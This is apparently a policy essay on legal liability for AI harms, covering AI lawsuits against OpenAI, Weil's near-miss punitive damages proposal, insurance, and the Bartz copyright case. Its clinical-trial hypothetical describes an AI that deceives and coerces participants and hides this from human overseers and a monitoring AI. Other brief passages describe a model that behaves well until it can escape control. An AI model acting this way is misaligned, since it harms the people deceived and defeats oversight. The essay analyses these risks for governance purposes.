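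The directive also makes the case easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, causation or both once the claimant has shown that they are likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm, the third party's role doesn't reduce what the company owes the victim. A European victim of a shooting like the one in Florida would still have to show that a defect in the chatbot contributed to it.

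Developers could still revive the old argument about books, however. The directive's preamble excludes information from the meaning of "product". In *Krone* (2021), decided under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper defective. A developer could argue the same about a chatbot's medical answers. Like American product liability law, the directive also has a gap for unreleased models. It provides compensation but not punitive damages.

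### What attorneys general can demand

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. The lawyers Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) note that eight more attorneys general, seven Republicans and one Democrat, followed on October 14 without waiting for federal AI rules. Each sued in their own state's courts, but all eight use the same counsel, and their complaints share much of the same text. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The second is that it collected children's data without proper consent.

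These suits avoid the hardest part of *Raine*, which is proving causation. The Florida Attorney General's June complaint relies on a state statute under which a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment, so the state doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. In that respect the suits resemble those that California can bring under SB 53, and they work more as regulation than as liability.

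The statute allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court counted a million Floridian users as a million violations, the maximum would be $10 billion, though a judge could count far fewer. Florida also wants OpenAI to give up its profits. A family can also ask for changes to the product, and the Habibs want ChatGPT kept from children until someone has independently verified its safety. But a family can drop such a demand in return for money, and it can't collect penalties on behalf of every consumer in the state.

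The attorneys general have also asked for orders that bear directly on catastrophic risk. In September, Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent guardrails and approval (WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026)). Arkansas wants OpenAI to stop testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards (Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*). The states also want a limit on models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can ensure that those models share human values (Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026)). Several complaints cite the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa's has a separate count about testing autonomous agents.

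Such an order would do far more than a fine, but the states are unlikely to get one this broad. Courts normally fit the remedy to the wrong. If the wrong is a false claim of safety, OpenAI can fix it by withdrawing the claim. To stop development, the states would have to rely on unfairness or on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the public. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend nuisance to opioid sales and threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. A judge in rural Florida may also hesitate to supervise research in San Francisco.

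The states have some procedural advantages. A federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Similar claims are before nine state courts, and OpenAI would have to win in all of them to avoid an order. However, a narrow order about children or advertising is much more likely than a halt to training.

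### Did the lawsuits change ChatGPT?

OpenAI has made several of the changes the plaintiffs wanted. It announced plans for parental controls on the day the Raines sued and launched them a month later. It now predicts users' ages and puts anyone whose age is in doubt into a more protective mode, according to its statement in Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app in February 2026 and introduced a version for teenagers in August. Human reviewers check accounts that its software flags and decide whether to contact the authorities. Character Technologies barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025.

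The timing suggests that the lawsuits helped prompt OpenAI's changes, but they were only one source of pressure. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and California passed a law on them the next month. Newspapers were covering the deaths throughout. OpenAI sometimes fixed such problems without a lawsuit. In April 2025, four months before the Raines sued, it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. Internal emails released in litigation could show whether warnings from OpenAI's lawyers prompted the later changes.

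It's even less clear whether the changes have prevented deaths. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media has questioned whether ChatGPT's protections for teenagers work as intended, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing suicides or serious self-harm before and after the changes.

### Would these precedents apply to a catastrophe?

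Of these lawsuits, the Florida State University cases most resemble a catastrophe, because a user allegedly got help with killing strangers. Someone planning a biological attack might also ask a model for facts, and the victims' lawyers would face the same arguments about products, speech and intervening crimes. The Florida court's reasoning may matter more for catastrophic risk than which side wins. If the court holds that developers are never liable for the criminal use of factual information, liability will do little to deter them from releasing a model that helps people make weapons. If it holds only that these answers were too easy to find elsewhere to create liability, a later plaintiff could still show that a model's instructions for growing a pathogen were hard to find.

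The precedents would help less if an AI system acted against its developer's intentions. There might be no user to blame and no conversation to protect as speech. The trial would focus on how the developer tested and contained the system, which rulings on flattery or parental controls barely address. Safety measures that protect children from chatbots, such as age prediction, also do nothing to stop an agent from escaping.

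Judges' reluctance to impose enormous liability could also defeat some victims' claims. After Con Edison's gross negligence blacked out New York City in 1977, a tenant fell on a dark staircase in his building. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the state's highest court denied him compensation from the utility because his landlord was the customer for the stairwell's electricity and the court wanted to limit the utility's liability. In November 2026 a California appeals court similarly refused to revive school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over social media's effects on children, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Suing could therefore be harder for institutions that bear a disaster's indirect costs than for the people it injures.

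Some critics think courts shouldn't take the lead in governing AI. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that judges without technical expertise could shape the technology in unintended ways while norms are still forming, and that Congress should set uniform rules. Until Congress acts, judges have to decide the cases in front of them, and better briefs would help.

These cases already attract many lawyers, because plaintiffs' firms can earn a share of any award and OpenAI can afford an excellent defence. One more lawyer for the Raines would probably change little. But neither side is paid to think about pathogens or escaped AI agents, and a plaintiff's lawyer might accept reasoning that wins her case but harms later victims. Outsiders can ask a court for permission to file an amicus ("friend of the court") brief. Such a brief could ask the Florida judge not to rule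 out later cases about dangerous, hard-to-find information. It would take weeks to write and could influence how courts treat the first lawsuit over a much larger attack.

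## A proposal to make developers pay for near misses

Suppose someone used an AI model to kill 100,000 people and the courts rejected every defence the developer raised. At the $10 million per life that US regulatory agencies use, the damages would be $1 trillion. The developer would go bankrupt after paying a small part of that, so the prospect of owing the rest could not have influenced its decisions.

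Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make AI developers pay before a catastrophe happens. Weil's paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages after a near miss, an incident that did limited harm but could have been a catastrophe. Courts would base the size of the award on the catastrophe that could have happened.

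### Why the money has to come from near misses

A developer and its customers get most of the benefit of a new model, while other people bear much of the risk. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Weil imagines a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50 billion. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. The expected harm exceeds the expected gain, but the bet is still worth taking for the company because it can't lose more than it owns.

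The usual remedy is to make whoever creates a risk pay for it. For pollution, economists often recommend a tax, because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. Weil, a former advocate of carbon taxes, told Filan that AI is different because officials can't reliably measure how dangerous a model is before its release, but victims can often trace a harm to a specific system. A tax on all large models would also charge careful and careless developers the same amount.

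Ordinary damages work for harms that a company is able to pay for. Weil puts the limit of existing insurance policies at around $10 billion, or roughly 1,000 deaths. Plaintiffs could not collect much larger judgments in full, and after a bad enough disaster there may be no working courts to sue in. A court could therefore make the company pay for the largest risks only after a near miss.

### The clinical trial example

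Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and it hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million.

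The people who deployed the system didn't want this behaviour, and they couldn't have been confident that the failure would be so limited. Suppose the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Anthropic took in $2 billion about every three weeks at its reported revenue rate in May 2026, so a threat of that size could plausibly delay a release.

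The award depends heavily on the probability:

| Chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe | Total punitive damages | Per participant | Ratio to ordinary damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | $10,000 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $100,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $1 million | 10 to 1 |
| 1 in 500 (Weil's figure) | $2 billion | $20 million | 200 to 1 |
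| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $100 million | 1,000 to 1 |

Two honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of 200, with one telling the jury $10 million and the other $2 billion. Weil replies to Filan that juries needn't be accurate as long as they aren't biased, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. This works for moderate awards, but a company can't pay more than it has, so very high guesses don't fully make up for low ones and the average payment will be too small.

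The $20 million figure also assumes that every such risk leads to a lawsuit. Suppose five companies each deploy a system that creates $2 billion of expected harm, and only one of the systems misbehaves visibly enough for anyone to sue. The five companies have created $10 billion of expected harm, but the one defendant pays $2 billion. To make each company expect to pay for its own risk, the award has to be five times larger, because a one-in-five chance of paying $10 billion is an expected payment of $2 billion. Each participant would then receive $100 million.

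Weil's general formula can make this correction. In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*, a plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*, are:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* ÷ *CT*) × (*EP* ÷ *EA*)

*N* is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate, here $2 billion. *CP* is the plaintiff's own ordinary damages, $100,000. *CT* is all the ordinary damages the defendant's conduct could be expected to cause. If that conduct had a one-in-five chance of causing $10 million in ordinary damages, *CT* is $2 million. If the last factor is 1, *S* is then $2 billion × ($100,000 / $2 million), or $100 million. However, Weil says *CT* is easy to estimate because it is the harm the system has actually done. On that reading *CT* is $10 million and *S* falls to $20 million, so the defendant would pay for only a fifth of the risk. A statute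 would need to specify that *CT* means expected harm, and the jury would then have to judge how likely a near miss had been.

The last factor measures how closely an injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve a plaintiff's expected injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, *EP* is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10 percent, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average for all injuries. A participant whom the system deceived would therefore get more than one who took a mislabelled pill. The factor is meant to stop developers from fixing small failures in ways that leave the catastrophic risk unchanged.

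To estimate *N*, Weil wants evaluators such as METR to test, for each way a model could cause a catastrophe, whether the model is capable of it and how likely it would be to do it. The jury would have to rely on what a reasonable developer could have known when deploying the model. This work falls to technical researchers at least as much as to lawyers.

### What the Supreme Court would allow

An award 200 times the ordinary damages would probably be unconstitutional under existing law. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer refused to settle claims against a customer who caused a fatal car crash, told him his assets were safe, and then at first refused to pay the full judgment against him. Utah's courts awarded him and his wife $1 million in ordinary damages and $145 million in punitive damages. The justices held that the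 punitive award violated due process and that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to ordinary damages would be acceptable. They thought a ratio of about one to one was probably right in that case because $1 million was already substantial.

In the clinical trial, a limit of nine to one would cap punitive damages at $90 million. That would be enough only if the chance of catastrophe was no more than about 1 in 11,000. A limit of one to one would be enough only for a chance of up to 1 in 100,000.

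The Court's reasoning is an even bigger problem for Weil's proposal than the ratio. Utah's supreme court had defended the award partly because State Farm hid its conduct so well that it would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. Weil uses the same argument to multiply an award by five when only one risk in five leads to a suit, and the U.S. Supreme Court was not persuaded by it. The Court also said that courts can't use punitive damages to decide other people's hypothetical claims. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury can't punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all the potential victims of the catastrophe Weil wants to prevent would be outside the lawsuit, and they would not yet have been harmed.

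The best precedent for Weil's proposal is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). An oil company had used a worthless deed to challenge another company's drilling rights, and the justices upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, a ratio of 526 to 1. They took account of the harm the scheme could have done if it had worked. But the potential harm that counts is harm to the plaintiff. A $1 trillion loss spread evenly over 340 million Americans is about $3,000 each, so the 100 participants' combined share of that would be only about $300,000.

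The Court also compares punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would make a $2 billion award look excessive, so raising such penalties would also help future plaintiffs.

State law is another obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that these damages should instead reflect the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability. Courts have not adopted their rule, and Weil told Filan not to expect judges to adopt his proposal either.

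A legislature could abolish the requirement in AI cases, and a clear statute would at least give companies fair notice of what they might owe. Making the payment a civil penalty that goes mostly to the state might be legally safer, because the ratio rule comes from cases about jury awards, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines. Weil already accepts that plaintiffs needn't receive all the money. Almost no state's wrongful death law awards damages for the value of a life to the person who lost it. Taken literally, that rule would set damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, so the statute would need to change it too.

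### The case for putting regulation first

Weil's essay replied to van der Merwe and colleagues, who would give tort law only a supporting role. They object that harms are hard to trace, that a company can pay damages only up to the limit of its assets, and that a suit can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. Most plaintiffs settle first, as Megan Garcia did with Character.AI, so judges make little new law. They also fear a "winner's curse", in which the companies most eager to release models are those that most underestimate the danger, and so are barely deterred by damages they never expect to pay.

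Weil has reasonable answers to most of these objections. Legislatures could set the liability rules in advance, and developers would respond to the expected cost without waiting for a judgment. Compulsory insurance would involve an insurer more cautious than an overconfident developer. Punitive damages in near-miss cases would address harms that exceed a company's assets. He admits that AI harms aren't perfectly traceable but expects them to be much easier to trace than the harms of climate change.

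His best argument against relying on regulation is that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. A regulator can require companies to adopt established safety practices, but it can't order them to discover better ones. A company that has to pay for any harm its model causes, however careful it was, has a reason to look for better practices. This is a good reason to add strict liability to regulation, but a weaker reason to put it first.

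Weil also says that regulators, like juries, have to estimate the size of the risk, and have to do it earlier, when they know less. But regulators usually need a much less exact estimate. Suppose a security measure costs $10 million and might prevent a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. The measure is worth requiring if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 1 in 100,000. A regulator who thinks the reduction is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 can confidently require it. A jury with the same evidence would have to choose an award between $100 million and $10 billion.

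Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that liability can discourage companies from investigating risks, because their findings may help plaintiffs. Weil's scheme might make this worse, since an internal memo with an estimated 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe could cost the company $2 billion. SB 53 limits the problem by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risk. Near-miss damages would therefore work better alongside regulation that produces the evidence.

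Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that strict liability would discourage developers from building useful models, because developers capture only part of the benefits they create. Weil would rather reward developers for those benefits directly, with grants, tax credits and prizes, than excuse them from paying for the harm they cause.

### When there is no near miss

Weil concedes that his scheme fails if catastrophes come without warning. In an essay for Noema, he explains that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only 10, they can cover up to 10 times that loss. If the largest insurable loss is $10 billion, those limits are $10 trillion and $100 billion. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so punitive damages could cover a catastrophe of that size only if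 there were about 1,600 near misses for each one.

Some dangerous systems might produce hardly any near misses. A model that understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Developers might also learn to remove the small, embarrassing failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil doubts that either problem is likely but has no firm evidence. The Hugging Face break-in at least shows that agents can reveal dangerous behaviour before they do enormous harm.

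In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) also admits that lawsuits can't fix the race between companies. If a developer publishes research that helps others catch up with the leader, the leader may hurry and release something dangerous. A victim could sue the leader but not the company that published the research. Even a developer that fears liability will also do too little safety research, because it is a public good that other companies can use without paying.

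Governments are also hard to deter, because they can often refuse to be sued and officials care more about politics than about damages that taxpayers would pay. If the US government took over the leading developers, the threat of liability would lose most of its deterrent effect. Foreign developers may have few assets in the country where their victims live, so Weil suggests treaties under which each country would enforce the other's judgments. The United States and China seem unlikely to sign one soon.

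Regulation shares some of these weaknesses. The EU would struggle to collect a fine from DeepSeek, and an agency might not dare to regulate a project run by its own government. But a regulator can act without waiting for a near miss, so Weil's concession about warnings is the strongest reason to put regulation first.

### Is building frontier AI like blasting with dynamite?

Near-miss damages would be of little use if plaintiffs first had to prove negligence, because courts usually ask a narrow question in negligence cases. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was necessary or could have been made in a smaller car. Weil expects that a developer that ran all the standard tests would likewise usually escape liability, even if it knew that its safeguards would probably fail.

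Weil therefore wants courts to treat training and deploying powerful, poorly understood AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, for which liability is strict. When deciding whether an activity qualifies, judges consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Frontier AI meets some of these criteria, since only a few companies train the most advanced models and they say they can't remove all the danger.

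But almost everyone could see that dynamite was dangerous, while experts still disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. AI also has more than a billion users, and many judges will think its benefits justify a lot of risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Weil calls the change modest but told Filan that judges were unlikely to make it unless someone persuaded them that AI was that dangerous.

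After the breaches that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, one lawyer suggested trying strict liability for ultrahazardous activities (Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*). He points out that judges and juries would no longer have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field that changes every few months. He accepts that the case is uncertain, because courts have traditionally applied this doctrine to physical injury and property damage, not to stolen data.

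The doctrine may work best for models that a company hasn't released. Courts seldom apply it to the maker of a dangerous object once it has been sold, but a developer that tests a model in-house still controls the activity. Product liability probably doesn't cover in-house testing, so strict liability for dangerous experiments would fill a gap.

Legislators could also define the activity narrowly. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes strict liability for systems that combine high levels of generality, capability and autonomy, except those that are demonstrably safe and controllable. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the responsible companies and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

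### Would insurers make developers more careful?

Under Weil's insurance requirement, a regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the amount of cover. The developer could deploy the model only if it found an insurer willing to provide that cover at an affordable price, or had enough capital to insure itself. Insurers would in effect decide which models get a licence. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned Newsom's experts that insurance probably won't work without liability behind it, since a company that nobody can successfully sue has little to insure.

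The record of insurance against cyberattacks isn't encouraging. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security hoped that insurers would identify the best security measures and reward companies that adopted them. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), insurers instead relied on questionnaires and mostly set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised the insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

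In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI to be harder still. Insurers have little data on past incidents, and there is no consensus on which safeguards work. Many businesses depend on the same few models, so one failure could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers may also find it cheaper to reduce liability than to reduce harm. After cyberattacks, lawyers hired by insurers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording what went wrong, in case plaintiffs obtained the records.

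Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but he completed the research before joining. His best evidence comes from nuclear power, where insurers in the 1970s estimated that serious incidents would occur about once every 400 years of reactor operation. That was roughly right, while a government report at the time gave a figure of once every 20,000 years. He thinks even crude premiums can help, because they rise as a company deploys AI more widely and so discourage excessive activity.

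The nuclear record shows that insurers can price a rare disaster with little data. But reactors run for decades with much the same design, while AI developers replace their models every few months. Trout himself considers this speed of change a more serious problem than the lack of past losses.

Insurers also sell very little cover for AI risks. The think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) says that OpenAI could reportedly get only about $300 million of cover, less than a sixth of the award in Weil's example. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million, and more than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could bear losses in the low tens of billions of dollars but almost nothing larger. Requiring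 $100 billion of cover would in practice ban the model. Weil would accept that for a model whose risks nobody would insure.

Another difficulty is that California and New York don't let insurers pay punitive damages, because the punishment would then fall on the insurer rather than the wrongdoer. A California developer's insurer would therefore have little reason to worry about near misses unless the legislature changed that rule or classified the payments as something other than punitive damages.

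Insurers generally want a limit on what they might owe. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided one for nuclear power by capping operators' liability and requiring them to buy insurance up to a set amount. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws on this precedent for AI, and CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar federal backstop. Weil objects that a cap on liability removes the incentive to prevent the largest disasters. He thinks it was more defensible for nuclear plants because regulators knew how to make them safe. Congress could instead cap the compulsory insurance and leave the liability unlimited. Developers might still fail to find cover, but they would remain liable for deaths beyond the insured amount.

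### Making rivals share the bill

Making other developers contribute would also raise the amount available. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that if one frontier company causes a catastrophe and can't pay in full, the others should cover the rest. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, based on a formula that might include their computing power and AI revenue. American states already use a similar system when an insurance company fails, and Price-Anderson makes every reactor operator contribute after a large enough accident at any plant.

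Friedman hopes that companies would then watch each other and share safety research, since a rival's carelessness could cost them billions. They might also form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as many large American law firms have done. Trout also recommends a mutual for AI developers. It could pay for safety research that no single company would fund, but companies cooperating this closely could also use safety standards to keep out new competitors.

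The extra money would help, but not enormously. If five companies of equal size shared liability, they could pay at most five times as much as one. In Weil's scheme, that would make up for near misses being five times rarer. After a real catastrophe, investors would probably sell stock in all the companies at once, so the pool would shrink when victims needed it most. And if each company's share of the liability depended on its computing power and revenue, a company couldn't reduce its share by being more careful. Schwarcz and Wolff find the same fault in cyber insurance premiums. To fix this, Friedman's scheme would need to include safety in the formula, which brings back the problem of how to measure it.

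### Could a legislature pass it?

Past tort reforms suggest that Weil's proposal would be hard to pass. He told Filan that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that when they reform tort law they usually limit liability. Some of the state legislators he had spoken to were afraid of opposing the technology industry. In California, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though it relied on negligence rather than strict liability.

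The EU has also retreated on AI liability. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. The directive would mainly have made it easier for victims to prove fault. Strict liability with billion-dollar punitive awards would go much further, so it looks very unlikely in the EU.

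A serious incident could make the proposal easier to pass. Weil points out that liability would then seem moderate beside a ban or a pause, both of which members of Congress have now proposed, and he wants a statute ready for that moment. Lawyers could start drafting from the SAFE AI Act's clause on unintended harm to third parties. In California, supporters could also propose a ballot initiative. A law in one large state might affect developers everywhere, since a company that sells nationally would have to consider what a jury in that state could award.

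Only a few academics seem to have worked out the details of such a law, so another good drafter could make a noticeable difference. Strict liability for dangerous tests and autonomous agents is probably the most promising place to start, because a state can adopt it without a change in Supreme Court precedent. Punitive damages of 200 to 1 would require winning the constitutional argument first.

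## Bartz v. Anthropic: copyright, trade secrets and the making of models

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, 1,500 times the most that California can fine a developer for one breach of SB 53. Weil's billion-dollar awards for near misses, by contrast, are still a proposal. Copyright can clearly cost AI companies a lot of money, but it is much less certain whether it can delay dangerous models or make them safer.

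### How Anthropic built its library

In early 2021 Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books. By July 2022 the company had downloaded at least seven million more copies from two other pirate libraries. It could have bought many of these books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog", according to *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a decision of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

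Anthropic later became less keen to train on pirated books, and in 2024 it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project. He emailed major publishers about licences, let the talks lapse, and then bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic kept the scans and the pirated files in a permanent research library, and its engineers chose books from it for training.

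Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company argued that all its copying was excused because every copy was made for a single purpose, training. Judge William Alsup disagreed, and in June 2025 he ruled separately on the training copies, the scans and the pirated library, with different results.

### The four fair-use factors

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges decide by weighing four factors, and Alsup applied them as follows:

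| Factor | Training copies | Scans of bought books | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Favours the authors |
| Nature of the work | Favours the authors | Favours the authors | Favours the authors |
| Amount copied | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Favours the authors |
| Effect on the market | Favours Anthropic | Neutral | Favours the authors |
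| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

To assess the purpose of a use, courts ask whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work. Alsup thought training plainly was, because the model learns statistical relationships between fragments of words and then writes new text. He compared it to a person reading books and later writing their own. He found scanning transformative for the narrower reason that it replaced a paper copy with one that was easier to store and search. He did not find the pirated copies transformative, because Anthropic used them to stock a library it could have paid for.

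The second factor favoured the authors throughout, because their books were expressive works and Anthropic had chosen them for the quality of the writing. On the third factor, Anthropic had copied whole books, but training a model takes billions of words, and the authors did not allege that Claude ever gave users text from their books, which Anthropic had used filters to prevent. Alsup said the case would have been different if users had received infringing answers.

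The fourth factor is the most contested. The authors argued that AI would flood the market with competing books, and Alsup replied that this was like complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write. That comparison is weak, since no school could produce competing books as fast as a model can. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, rejected the comparison. He still ruled for Meta because the authors in that case had little evidence, but he warned that "market dilution" could defeat fair use in a case with stronger evidence.

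### The settlement

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated copies. Copyright owners can claim statutory damages, which are fixed sums per work that don't depend on proving a loss. The range is normally $750 to $30,000, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The class action covered 482,460 works:

| Amount per work | Total |
|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million |
| About $3,100 (settlement, before fees and costs) | $1.5 billion |
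| $150,000 (maximum) | $72.4 billion |

Judge Alsup put Claude's annual revenue at a little over $1 billion, so even a tenth of the maximum damages could have ruined Anthropic. The company settled for $1.5 billion in August 2025. By the time the court gave final approval in July 2026, Anthropic had grown so much that the settlement equaled only about two weeks of revenue.

Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in 2027, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). It must also destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers only books that have a standard identifying number and whose owners registered them promptly with the US Copyright Office, which is why the list is much shorter than the seven million copies. Owners of other works can still sue, and so can anyone with a claim about Claude's answers or about Anthropic's conduct since August 25, 2025.

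The settlement also didn't affect Anthropic's models. Anthropic stated that it hadn't trained any commercially released model on files from the two large pirate libraries. One author still asked for models to be deleted, and others wanted a licensing scheme or an end to training on scanned books. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the judge replied that these requests went beyond what the settlement could provide.

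### Where the appeals stand

No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether training a generative model is fair use, and *Bartz* settled before one could.

The closest decision came on September 29, 2026, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected ROSS Intelligence's fair use defense. The start-up had trained a legal search tool on material made from thousands of headnotes, the short case summaries that Thomson Reuters' editors write. ROSS was building a direct substitute for Thomson Reuters' service and could have used the court opinions, which are free (National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*). But the tool only retrieved passages from those opinions, and the judges distinguished it from AI that writes new text.

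The decision could still hurt developers of generative AI, because the court counted lost income from selling training licences as harm to the market. Both California judges had refused to do that. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests the rulings can be reconciled if evidence about licences matters only after a court has decided that the training wasn't transformative.

Two other appeals concerned the removal of authors' names and copyright notices. On September 16 the Ninth Circuit held that an AI coding assistant does not "remove" credits when it writes code without them, as Khurana & Khurana's *Generated, Not Copied* (2026) explains. On December 4 the Second Circuit revived a suit by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet, which say that OpenAI removed bylines from their articles before training on them. The judges decided only that the unauthorised copying was enough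 of an injury for the sites to sue, according to Infobae's *Un tribunal de apelaciones reactivó la demanda de dos medios contra OpenAI* (2026).

The next important ruling will probably come from a trial judge in New York, who is considering claims by *The New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If every work qualified for statutory damages, the minimum would be $8.1 billion and the maximum $1.62 trillion. A judge is unlikely to approve anything near the maximum, because courts have doubted that such totals are compatible with due process, but $8.1 billion would be a serious cost even for OpenAI.

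The Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI on September 1. It argued that training is fair use and that judges should treat a model's answers as a separate question. The brief isn't binding, but the copyright scholar Matthew Sag thinks the department mostly got the law right (Sag, in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*). The Copyright Office had been more cautious in 2025, when it said that whether training is fair use depends on the facts of each case.

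### Would paying for books slow anyone down?

Under Alsup's ruling, a developer only has to buy one copy of each book. If buying and scanning a used book costs $20, two million books would cost $40 million, which Anthropic earned in nine or ten hours in May 2026.

If courts required licences instead, the bill would be larger. HarperCollins reportedly agreed in 2024 to license some of its books to an AI company for three years at $5,000 a title. At that price, 500,000 books would cost $2.5 billion, or three to four weeks of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic could pay that without cancelling a model, but a start-up could not afford it. Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation* reports that the Justice Department argued against compulsory licences because they would leave the market to a few rich firms. Fewer competitors might mean less of a race,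 but those left would be the frontier developers, whose models pose most of the catastrophic risk.

The department also warned that licensing would slow American AI down and help foreign rivals, but it was careful not to call paid licences an existential threat to the industry (The Insider's *Минюст США поддержал обучение ИИ на защищенных авторским правом текстах*). This concession is useful because the department had good reason to exaggerate the harm.

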